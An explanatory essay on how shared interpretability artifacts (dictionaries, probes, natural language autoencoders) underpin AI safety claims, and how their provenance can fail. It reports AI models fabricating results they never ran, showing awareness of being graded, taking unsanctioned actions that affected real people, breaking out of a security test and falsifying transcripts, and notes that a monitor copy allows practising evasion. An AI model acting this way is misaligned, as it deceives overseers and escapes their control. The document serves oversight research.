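# Provenance and integrity of shared interpretability artifacts used in AI safety claims

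## What interpretability artifacts are and how a safety claim comes to depend on them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. An interpretability artifact is any reusable file or database for examining a model's internals, most commonly a dictionary of features, a trained probe, or a stored collection of activations and labels. Much of the research relies on artifacts shared between groups. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model represents deception, for example, will often download a tool that another group trained, along with that group's notes on how to interpret its results. These artifacts matter for safety because a model's outputs alone may not reveal behavior such as deceiving users or deliberately underperforming on tests, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*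 (2025). An evaluation that examines the internals might detect such behavior, provided the files it relies on are sound.

### Activations, dictionaries and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token, called activations, through a stack of layers, or blocks. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and the main channel running through them, the residual stream, holds 2,304 numbers per token. Activations differ across the model, so anyone who reads them has to specify the exact layer and component, called the hook point.

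A single one of these numbers rarely means anything on its own. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network packs in more concepts than it has numbers to hold them, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is an attempt to unpack them. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it in two steps. With $x$ for the activations of one token, the encoder computes

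$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of $x$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, which is fixed once training ends, and a strength $f_i(x)$, which changes from token to token. The number of features $M$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$. In Google's dictionaries the function $\sigma$ is a JumpReLU, which keeps a value if it exceeds that feature's own threshold $\theta_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Training, in its basic form, minimizes $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_0$, where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of features with nonzero strength. The dictionary's L0 is the average of that number over many tokens.

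A dictionary never reconstructs the activations perfectly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is a respectable result, but the dictionaries may have no features for the remaining variance, which could be as much as 35%.

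Training produces a dictionary of numbered features without names. Templeton and colleagues refer to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as 34M/31164353, and the prefix is necessary because a feature index identifies a feature only within a particular dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries, each with 131,000 features, that shared a model (Llama 3 8B), a layer and a training set and differed only in the random seed. About 30% of the features appeared in both. The loss may be smaller than this figure suggests, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the features that reappear carry most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. However, nothing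 in training ensures that a feature that reappears will have the same number.

Researchers find out what a numbered feature responds to by running a large body of text through the model and saving the passages that activate the feature most. A language model then usually writes a short description of the feature, called a feature label, from those passages. An activation database stores the features, passages and labels together; the website Neuronpedia hosts a well-known one. Sharkey and colleagues treat such descriptions as hypotheses that need testing. They cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the example passages came from.

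### Probes

A dictionary starts from the model and looks for whatever is there. A probe starts from a concept. The researcher collects texts with known labels, honest and deceptive for instance, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier to separate them. The plainest version is a weighted sum that the user compares with a threshold:

$$s(x) = \frac{w \cdot x}{c} + b, \qquad \text{flag the text if } s(x) > \tau$$

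Here $w$ holds one learned weight per activation, $c$ is a fixed scale (1 if the maker used none), $b$ is a bias and $\tau$ is the threshold. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard linear probe as a logistic regression, which maps $s(x)$ to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the scores. The maker sets the threshold by choosing what rate of false alarms to accept. For one of its more elaborate probes, the paper marks the score that only 1% of honest cases would exceed. Somebody who downloads $w$ and $b$ without $\tau$ can rank cases by score but can't tell which ones the maker would flag.

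If a single probe detects no deception, that is only weak evidence that the model is honest. Probes pick up correlations, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on what the model writes. There may also be many directions that a deception probe could find. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the direction a deception probe had found and trained a new probe. The number of directions they found ranged from about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to nearly 100 in two larger models.

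### Why researchers download instead of training

Fitting a linear probe takes little compute once the labeled texts exist, though assembling the texts can take considerable work. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts. Training dictionaries can take much more compute. For the first release of *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 dictionaries on the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting the variants with different L0. The main set holds more than 30 million features. The job took over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. A single hook point in the 9-billion-parameter model needed about 100 tebibytes. The successor, for the Gemma 3 models, was larger still, with about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope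 2* (2025) announcement.

Hardly any academic group could repeat this, so many papers depend on the same few sets of files. SAELens, an open-source library for training and using dictionaries, downloads one from the hosting site Hugging Face when the user supplies the names of the release and the dictionary within it. A researcher can then get a list of active features without ever looking at the file.

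### One claim, followed down

In an invented example, a researcher claims that "the model shows no sign of deception on these prompts." The researcher ran 200 prompts through the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, encoded the activations with a downloaded dictionary, picked three features whose labels mention deception, and found none of them active above a chosen strength. To repeat the measurement, a second researcher would need all of the following, which together make up the claim's identity record.

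| Item | Entry for the invented claim |
|---|---|
| Model revision | Gemma 3 4B, chat version, one exact saved version |
| Tokenizer and chat template | the ones supplied with that version; how the start token was treated |
| Numerical precision | model in 16-bit numbers, dictionary in 32-bit |
| Hook point | residual stream after block 17, counting from 0 |
| Input scaling | none needed |
| Dictionary weights | the exact file for layer 17, about 16,000 features, medium L0 |
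| Feature index | three numbers, valid in that file only |
| Label table | Neuronpedia's labels on a stated date |
| Threshold | the file's JumpReLU thresholds, plus the researcher's own cutoff |
| Loading code | the SAELens version and the function that loaded the model |

Most of these entries, including the hook point, can be wrong without causing an error message. Gemma Scope has dictionaries for three places in each layer and numbers the layers from 0. The Hugging Face software returns a list whose first element comes from before any block has run, so *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reads the output of block $\ell$ from element $\ell+1$. Someone who wants block 17 and reads element 17 gets the output of block 16 instead. The dictionary still runs on that output, and features still activate. SAELens' *training saes* page requires the dictionary's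 input dimension to match the size of the activations at the hook point, but checking the size doesn't catch this mistake because both blocks' outputs are the same size.

Incorrectly scaled activations can make a feature output zero when it should be active. Suppose the encoder weights turn a correctly scaled activation into 3.0, the bias is −1.0 and the threshold is 1.5. The sum is 2.0, which is above the threshold, so the feature outputs 2.0. At half the scale, the sum is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature outputs exactly zero. Gemma Scope rescaled its finished weights so that users need not scale anything. The Llama Scope dictionaries, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B, do require users to scale activations, using a value computed over a whole dataset. The decoder bias can cause a similar error. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted it before encoding during training, then built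 that step into the released encoder, so a user who also subtracts it by hand subtracts it twice.

A description that gives a dictionary's release, model, layer and number of features may still not identify a single file. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) and the paper on symbolic matching both use a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but the two dictionaries are different. One is for the chat model and has an L0 of 153. The other is for the base model, has an L0 of 114, and is the default release for which Neuronpedia holds explanations. The same feature number refers to unrelated features in the two dictionaries.

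Whether a dictionary was trained on the base or chat model can itself matter. Lieberum and colleagues spliced base-model dictionaries into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found that, on average, they hurt its predictions barely more than dictionaries trained on the chat model did. But a dictionary that transfers well on average can still lack the feature a safety claim needs. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat text had them.

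Chat templates wrap a conversation in the markers a model requires and determine which parts of it the model receives. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that the default templates for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 remove earlier blocks of reasoning, but they kept those blocks for Kimi K3. Researchers must also decide whether to include the start token. Lieberum and colleagues left it out of the training data, so its feature strengths are not very informative.

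Numerical precision probably matters less. *HalluSAE* (2026) runs the model in 32-bit and the dictionary in 16-bit, while other papers use different combinations. Lieberum and colleagues found that the choice between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic had a negligible effect on how well their dictionaries reconstruct activations. But a JumpReLU sets any value below its threshold to zero, so rounding alone can turn off a feature that is just above the threshold. This can distort a claim about three features more than an average over thousands.

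Results from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also depend on the code used to load the model and the dictionary. SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that the default way of loading a model in a companion library alters the activations and "may break your SAE", and recommends a different function. Version numbers belong in the record for the same reason, since version 6 of SAELens changed how dictionaries load. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists two SAELens versions for different parts of its work, a detail that can matter when a result fails to reproduce.

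A negative claim is especially fragile because the readings can be all zeros whether the instrument is broken or the model is honest. Even when every entry in the record is correct, the reading does not establish the claim by itself. Templeton and colleagues showed that their chosen features usually fire on the right kind of text, but they had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires whenever such text appears. A claim of "no sign of deception" depends on that reliability. They also caution that a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying.

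### How the chain breaks

An artifact can let a claim down in four ways, which call for different remedies:

- It was wrong from the start: the maker uploads weights from a failed training run under the description of a good one.
- It was right, but somebody used it under the wrong conditions: a dictionary for block 17 receives activations from block 16.
- It changed after release: the owner replaces the file and keeps its name.
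- It is no longer available: the host deletes the repository, and nobody can repeat the measurement.

Integrity, provenance and correctness are easy to confuse when discussing these failures. An artifact has integrity if it is unchanged from the version its maker released. Its provenance is the record of who made it, from what, how, and what anyone later did to it. It is correct if it measures what it is described as measuring. An artifact can have integrity and provenance and still be incorrect.

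The standard tools mostly serve integrity and provenance. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, here with the SHA-256 algorithm, that changes if the file changes. Revision pinning means requesting one exact version of a file by its commit identifier (the code for one saved state of a repository) rather than by a name that can later point to a different version. A digital signature is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key approved a given file. Setting a revision does not always pin the file. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists a branch name, a tag or a commit as a valid "revision", but *B615*, a rule in the Python security checker Bandit, flags the branch name "main" and the tag "v1.0.0" as unsafe because an attacker could put a different file behind either.

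None of these tools would detect a mistake the maker published in good faith. For example, Google's own page for the Gemma 3 4B chat dictionaries describes one folder of them as trained on the 270-million-parameter base model, and its sample code tries to load layer 12 from that folder. McDougall and colleagues list layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for the 4B model; layer 12 is on their list for the 270M model. Both small errors look like text left over from another page, and a user would probably catch them. A wrong feature label is harder to catch. A checksum can establish that the label table is the one its maker released, but not that a feature labeled "deception" tracks deception. That is an empirical question, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed metric for the quality of a dictionary or its features.

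## How AI laboratories identify interpretability evidence in their safety documents

An AI laboratory that releases a new model usually publishes a system card with it, a long report on what the model can do, how the laboratory tested it and what risks remain. Anthropic's cards regularly include a section on evidence from the model's internals. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, has one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section commentary, shows that the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 does too. Anthropic builds its own tools for reading Claude because they have to be trained on Claude's activations, which outsiders cannot record.

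### Two findings about Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, works through two findings in some detail. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) Both findings depend on a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation $x$ at one token and writes a description $t$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to rebuild the activation:

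$$x \xrightarrow{\ \text{verbalizer}\ } t \xrightarrow{\ \text{reconstructor}\ } \hat{x}$$

The model that writes the descriptions and the model that reconstructs activations from them both start as copies of the model under study. Reinforcement learning trains them together to bring the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to the original activation $x$. A description that carries no information about the activation would not help the reconstructor. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even interpretable. They found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they used independent methods to check their case studies.

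For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave an NLA to a Claude-based automated investigator. The investigator read transcripts that behavioral monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for places where the decoded activations contradicted what the model wrote or went beyond it. Claude grouped the results into patterns, which people then reviewed. The card lists ten patterns, including leaving out a caveat that the model internally treats as important and acting as if a user had given approval when the user had not. Anthropic judged that none indicates a significant misalignment concern.

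One of the two worked examples comes from a coding chat in which the model could not run code. It wrote two versions of a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively." The NLA's descriptions at those tokens included the phrases "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary." Readers can tell from the transcript that the report was false, because there were no runs. Only the NLA's descriptions support the further claim that the model represented the report as false while writing it, which would make the report closer to a lie than to a mistake.

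The other example is a simulated conversation, covering many months, with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. The model behaved well and kept pointing the user toward a therapist and other people. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the NLA produced phrases such as "reward-model scoring example." Good behavior in a test is less reassuring if the model takes the situation for a test. But the evidence is weaker here than in the coding case, because the conversation was synthetic and the verbalizer, itself a language model, may be describing artificial-looking text, whether or not the model under study was acting on any belief about graders. There is some corroboration much later in the conversation, where the model's visible reasoning briefly mentioned the possibility that the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test.

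### The identity record for these findings

To repeat the coding example, an outsider would need an identity record like the one given for the invented claim about Gemma. The table compares what Anthropic provides, in its white-box section and the NLA paper cited there, with what Gemma Scope 2 users can obtain.

| Item | Coding example, Mythos 5.1 | A Gemma Scope 2 dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | "an early snapshot," not identified further | public Gemma 3 weights, one exact saved version |
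| Hook point | residual stream; no layer given | layer and component listed for each file |
| Instrument | an NLA; no version given | a file the user can download and hash |
| Label source | text the NLA generates | Neuronpedia's table, or the user's own labels |
| Threshold | five-point rating; no cutoff given | JumpReLU thresholds stored in the file |
| Available to outsiders | a few quoted phrases | every item above |

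The snapshot is the entry most likely to mislead a careless reader. The card's evaluations use the final model by default, but Anthropic clearly states that all activations in this analysis come from the early snapshot. The findings therefore describe an earlier version of the released model. They may well apply to the released model too, but the section includes no comparison that would show this.

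Secrecy doesn't explain all the gaps. On the next page of the same card, Anthropic reports that it examined 500 transcripts from one set of evaluations and 300 from another for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. For a test of covert sabotage described later in the card, it names the monitor model, Claude Opus 4.8, and gives the number of tasks, 24. The white-box section gives neither the number of transcripts nor the version of the investigator. Including these details would reveal nothing about Claude's weights, and the number of transcripts would help readers judge how often a pattern appeared.

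The identity record for an NLA also needs the sampling settings, which dictionaries don't require. An NLA has no index or table of labels. It writes a new description each time, and if it samples its words, a second run on the same activation can produce a different sentence. Repeating a reading exactly would therefore require the sampling settings as well as the weights. Anthropic has also used dictionaries for Claude Opus 4.7, deriving features from contrasting pairs of texts for preset concepts such as deception and awareness of being evaluated, and using them to monitor transcripts from training.

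### Percentages and corrections

Some cards give rates as well as examples, which makes the threshold for counting an instance more important. In a review of the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) reported hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in high-risk coding environments. The corresponding headline figure for Mythos Preview, two months earlier, was awareness of being evaluated in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral test suite. These figures do not establish a decline, because they describe different texts and each depends on a rule for how explicit an internal sign must be before it counts. For example, if 240 of 1,000 episodes contain a clear reference to a grader and another 150 contain something vaguer, such as "a test-like task," the rate for the same model and tool is 24% under a strict rule and 39%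 under a loose one.

The June card also includes a stronger conclusion, quoted by a commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, that interpretability analyses indicate Mythos 5 is aware of transgressing when it takes reckless or destructive actions for a user. Readers can't check this without the interpretability readings behind it. The coding example shows how much such a conclusion could depend on a few decoded phrases.

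The cards change after release, so a citation should include the date of the version used. Anthropic (2026) keeps a changelog in the June card. On June 25 it changed the executive summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. It also corrected its account of a benchmark called BenchCAD, which had described a grading change that was not yet in place for the runs behind the published scores. Any reader could have caught the first error by comparing two sections, but the second would have been very hard to find without access to the runs. A white-box section could also misdescribe the method used, and an outsider would be no more likely to notice.

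### What outsiders can download

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 so that safety researchers outside the company could study the internals of capable models, including what happens during jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations and sycophancy. It covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Readers of a paper that uses it can look for errors by rerunning the measurement on the same files or trying different prompts, and if they think a label is wrong, they can show why.

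The results are limited to Gemma. Google's most capable models belong to a different family, Gemini, and a dictionary trained on Gemma 3 can't be used to check a statement about Gemini's internals. Around the time of the release, the company's interpretability team was lowering its ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, described a move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and toward problems where the team could measure progress directly.

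Anthropic publishes artifacts too, for other organizations' models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained NLAs for several popular open models. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced in *Circuits Updates* an improved "lens," a single linear map per layer for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They released the code, the lenses, and a demonstration on an open Qwen model hosted by Neuronpedia. Skeptics can use these files to test whether the methods work at all, for example by giving an open model a coding task like the one above and seeing what its NLA produces. Good results would make the Mythos 5.1 reading more believable but would not confirm it, because the NLA for Mythos was trained separately and could have its own faults.

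The public can check the interpretability tools for open models in detail, but AI laboratories do not release the tools behind the safety claims about the most capable models.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

Those internal instruments are likely to become more important. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks fully to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what models are doing. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

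Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns one in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a security exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, as Lindsey puts it, and a transcript may not show that.

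Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. That level of reliability is reasonable for how Anthropic used its NLA on Mythos 5.1, which was to look for problems in transcripts already under suspicion. But it gives little reassurance when a monitor raises no alarm, because that result is as ambiguous as a dictionary reading of all zeros. To interpret it, a reader would need a measured miss rate for a stated version of the monitor.

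### What evaluators can see

Outside evaluators could in principle check an instrument that the public can't have, but working on site does not guarantee them access to a model's internals. After AI agents broke out of a security test at OpenAI in July 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days on site. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. It could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers as well. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one, and neither contained the word "activation" or "interpretability". Activations would have given the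 evaluators a useful second source, since they had to reconstruct the episode from records that the agents had partly edited. But activations might not have been enough, because most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long stretches in complex environments, according to the Google DeepMind team, which Henry also quotes.

Outside evaluators have since gained more access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) included a plan for METR to review Anthropic's incidents independently. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR,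 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms specify who gets access and what they may publish, but not whether an evaluator may run an NLA, see its settings or keep a record of its version. At Anthropic, employee-like access plausibly includes all of that, since the company's own researchers need it to do the same work. At OpenAI, it would depend on the scope agreed with each assessor. Goodfire's inclusion at least suggests such access, since it specializes in interpretability.

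Laboratories may withhold artifacts to protect commercial and security-sensitive information, as their right to redact suggests. They may also withhold an NLA because both of its halves start as copies of the model under study, so publishing the NLA for Mythos 5.1 would come close to publishing Mythos 5.1. There is also a case for keeping any production monitor private, since someone who has a copy can practice evading it.

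These are all reasons against publication, but they apply much less to a confidential check. For the coding example, an evaluator inside Anthropic could record the NLA's checksum, decode the same tokens again and compare the result with the published phrases. The evaluator could then run a matching control session in which the model has a code tool and runs the simulation. If the NLA's output still described the results as fabricated, that would cast doubt on the finding. The evaluator would need to publish only the outcome, the layer and the checksum, and the weights can't be recovered from a checksum. Readers could then at least tell whether two cards relied on the same NLA.

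The value of such a check depends on the evaluator's independence. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. This is a good reason to have a second organization repeat any test Goodfire runs on OpenAI's internal tools, though it doesn't make Goodfire's assessments wrong.

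## The GPT-2 Small dictionaries whose published scores did not reproduce

When a model and its dictionary are both public, anyone can check the maker's scores. In February 2024, Sam Marks checked dictionaries that Joseph Bloom had just released for GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study. Marks's scores were far worse than the published ones. The two discussed the gap in the comments under Bloom's announcement and found that no calculation error by either of them explained it.

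### What the loss measures

Bloom (2024) released 12 dictionaries in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, one for the residual stream going into each of GPT-2 Small's 12 blocks. Each dictionary has about 25,000 features and is for activations of 768 numbers per token. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public dataset of web text. The announcement gives the learning rate, the sparsity penalty and the number of training tokens, but not the length of the texts.

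Bloom's main score was cross-entropy loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

To score a dictionary, the evaluator replaces the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, runs the rest of the model and recomputes the loss. Without a dictionary, GPT-2 Small had a loss of about 3.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of 3.7% for the correct token. With Bloom's dictionaries, the loss was between 3.32 and 3.57. One commenter objected that a rise of 0.3 is substantial, roughly the gap on a different dataset between a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a 410-million-parameter one. Bloom agreed to call the scores good only in comparison with earlier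 dictionaries.

Marks picked layers 1 and 7 and ran separate evaluation code on them.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, published | 3.33 | 3.45 |
| Loss, Marks's first attempt | 5.95 | 4.29 |
| Loss, Marks on OpenWebText | 6.45 | 4.38 |
| L0, published | 14.7 | 57.3 |
| L0, Marks on OpenWebText | 15 | 59.2 |

A loss of 6.45 means a typical probability of about 0.16% for the correct token, about 23 times lower than the published score implies. But the L0 figures nearly matched the published ones, so anyone who checked only L0 would have concluded that the dictionaries worked as described.

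### The search for the cause

A bug was a reasonable first guess, because the day after the release somebody had found one in Bloom's code for reviving features that never activate. Bloom later found that the dictionaries were still quite good despite it. Marks thought the new error was equally likely to be in his own evaluation code or Bloom's, and suggested that Bloom might have included padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length. Padding is easy to predict and would make the loss look better than it was.

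Bloom recomputed the loss on more data and got good scores again. Text sampled from the model with a dictionary in place also read about as well as before. Bloom now mainly suspected that Marks had used the wrong hook point, since these dictionaries apply to a block's input rather than its output. The next most likely causes, in Bloom's view, were padding and a difference in datasets.

Marks had already confirmed that two software libraries returned the same activations, and the matching L0 was further evidence against a wrong hook point. Switching to OpenWebText, Bloom's training data, made the loss slightly worse, so the dataset did not explain the discrepancy. Bloom reported using little padding. Logan Riggs, another researcher, then tried to reproduce the scores and got results closer to Bloom's, which suggested that Marks had prepared the text differently.

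Marks proposed an exchange in which Bloom would evaluate dictionaries that Marks had helped release. The first one Bloom loaded performed very badly until Bloom adjusted for the decoder bias. This seemed at first to explain why the published scores had not reproduced, but Marks pointed out that both codebases already subtracted that bias before encoding. Bloom tried the adjustment on the rest of Marks's dictionaries, and it helped only some of them.

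Riggs found that the real cause was text length. Bloom had trained and scored the dictionaries on texts of 128 tokens, about a hundred English words, while Marks's evaluation used texts of any length. The dictionaries did about as well as Bloom had reported up to 128 tokens and got markedly worse beyond that. Marks limited the texts to 128 tokens and reproduced the published results.

Bloom and a collaborator then ran a fuller test with texts of 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 Small can take. Reconstruction error and the number of active features both rose steeply after the 128th position, especially in the early layers. Seven-eighths of the positions in a text of that length come after that point. On a reading test with 20 sentences of context, GPT-2 Small alone answered 41.9% of the questions correctly, but with an early-layer dictionary in place it got almost none right.

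### Why longer texts probably caused the failure

GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a text and adds it to the token's own vector before the first block:

$$x_t = E[\text{token}_t] + P[t]$$

Training a dictionary on 128-token texts exposes it to only the first 128 position vectors. At token 500, its input contains $P[500]$, which it was never trained to reconstruct. Pythia, the model family that Marks's dictionaries were trained on, uses rotary embeddings instead of position vectors. These encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention calculation and add nothing directly to the residual stream. Marks's Pythia dictionary for layer 1 was also trained on texts of at most 128 tokens, but it did not fail on longer ones.

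This comparison is suggestive, but the two sets of dictionaries also differed in other ways. For example, Marks had trained on texts of varying length, which he offered as a second possible explanation. Bloom's collaborator accepted that position vectors could account for most of the failure at layer 0 but doubted that they could at later layers, where the activations are about ten times larger and the position vector is only a small part of them. Bloom planned to train new GPT-2 dictionaries on longer texts, which would show whether that fixes the problem.

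### A separate disagreement over squared error

The two also reported different values for mean squared error, the average squared difference between activations and their reconstruction. Marks traced most of this gap to scaling. As Marks read Bloom's code, training minimized

$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

where the second term penalizes the sum of the feature strengths. If every activation and feature strength doubles, the first term stays the same and the second doubles, so later layers, which have larger activations, face a stronger push toward sparsity. Bloom's announcement had said the opposite, on the assumption that the squared error was not divided by anything and would quadruple. Another commenter quoted the divisor from the code with a square root in it. In that case both terms double and the balance between them doesn't change.

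Both researchers had also averaged the squared error over the entries of the activation vector, whereas the usual definition sums it. A total squared error of 384 would appear as 0.5 for GPT-2 Small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, and as 0.75 for Marks's Pythia model, whose vectors have 512. Marks suggested reporting the percentage of variance explained instead. Bloom's code had calculated that measure without subtracting the mean activation, but correcting this barely changed the results.

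### A base-model dictionary on a chat model

In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a question posted on Hugging Face, ShayanShamsi reported a milder mismatch with a Gemma Scope dictionary. The dictionary was made for layer 20 of the base version of Gemma 2 9B, but ShayanShamsi used it on the chat version. The folder name gave its average L0 as 68. On an 83-token prompt, the first token had 5,245 active features. The other 82 tokens averaged 105, and 47 of them had more than 100.

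The first token was almost certainly the start token, which Lieberum and colleagues left out of both their training data and their scores. Including it would raise the average for this prompt from 105 to 167. The user had also counted only features with a strength above 1, whereas L0 counts every feature above zero, so the true L0 was at least as high as these counts.

Google replied that this was expected, because chat models generally have larger activations, which make more features fire. Larger activations can push a feature over its threshold even if they point in the same direction, just as activations at half their proper scale can turn a feature off.

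The explanation is plausible, and the earlier results Google linked to show the same pattern in Mistral 7B, where a base-model dictionary had an L0 of 95 on the base model and 126 on the chat model. But L0 also varies between prompts, so one short prompt can differ from an average even on the base model. Lieberum and colleagues averaged over 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Running the same prompt through the base model would have shown how much of the difference came from the chat model.

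A dictionary can still be useful even if extra features are active. In the Mistral test, replacing the chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by only 0.10. Base dictionaries also barely hurt the Gemma 2 chat model's predictions, but Lieberum and colleagues found that they reconstructed its activations less accurately. They speculated that chat training mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A safety claim may depend on those new features, though. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024) concluded that transfer depends on the model and on how developers fine-tune it. This user had a simple alternative, because Google had also released dictionaries trained on the chat version for layers 9, 20 and 31.

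### The missing condition of use

In both cases the file was intact, so a checksum would have matched. Its maker had described it honestly but left out a condition on which the published number depended. Bloom's scores held for texts of up to 128 tokens, and the L0 of 68 held for the base model on long passages of ordinary text. Even a known-answer test, which compares an artifact's output on fixed inputs with published values, would have missed the GPT-2 problem if all the inputs were short.

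The two mismatches could lead to different mistakes in a safety claim. Larger activations can make a feature labeled "deception" fire when the model is not representing deception. A dictionary that has stopped reconstructing the activations can make the feature fire when it shouldn't or fail to fire when it should, and an AI agent's transcript would pass 128 tokens almost immediately.

### What makers now publish

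Makers now document these conditions much better. Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb* page, for the first of Bloom's dictionaries, lists a context size of 128 along with the hook point and the dataset. The configuration file of a dictionary trained with SAELens can also record whether the texts began with a start token, how the maker scaled the activations and whether to subtract the decoder bias. These details cover most of what Marks and Bloom had to rule out by hand. The model card for *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* gives a maximum training text length of 8,192 tokens and identifies which element of the software's output corresponds to each layer.

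Each Gemma Scope 2 dictionary comes with a configuration file that gives its exact L0. To make the chat dictionaries for Gemma 2, Google had wrapped ordinary documents in chat markers. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues instead started from the base-model dictionaries and trained them further on real user prompts and the chat model's own responses. This should make the chat dictionaries a better match for the conversations that safety researchers want to study.

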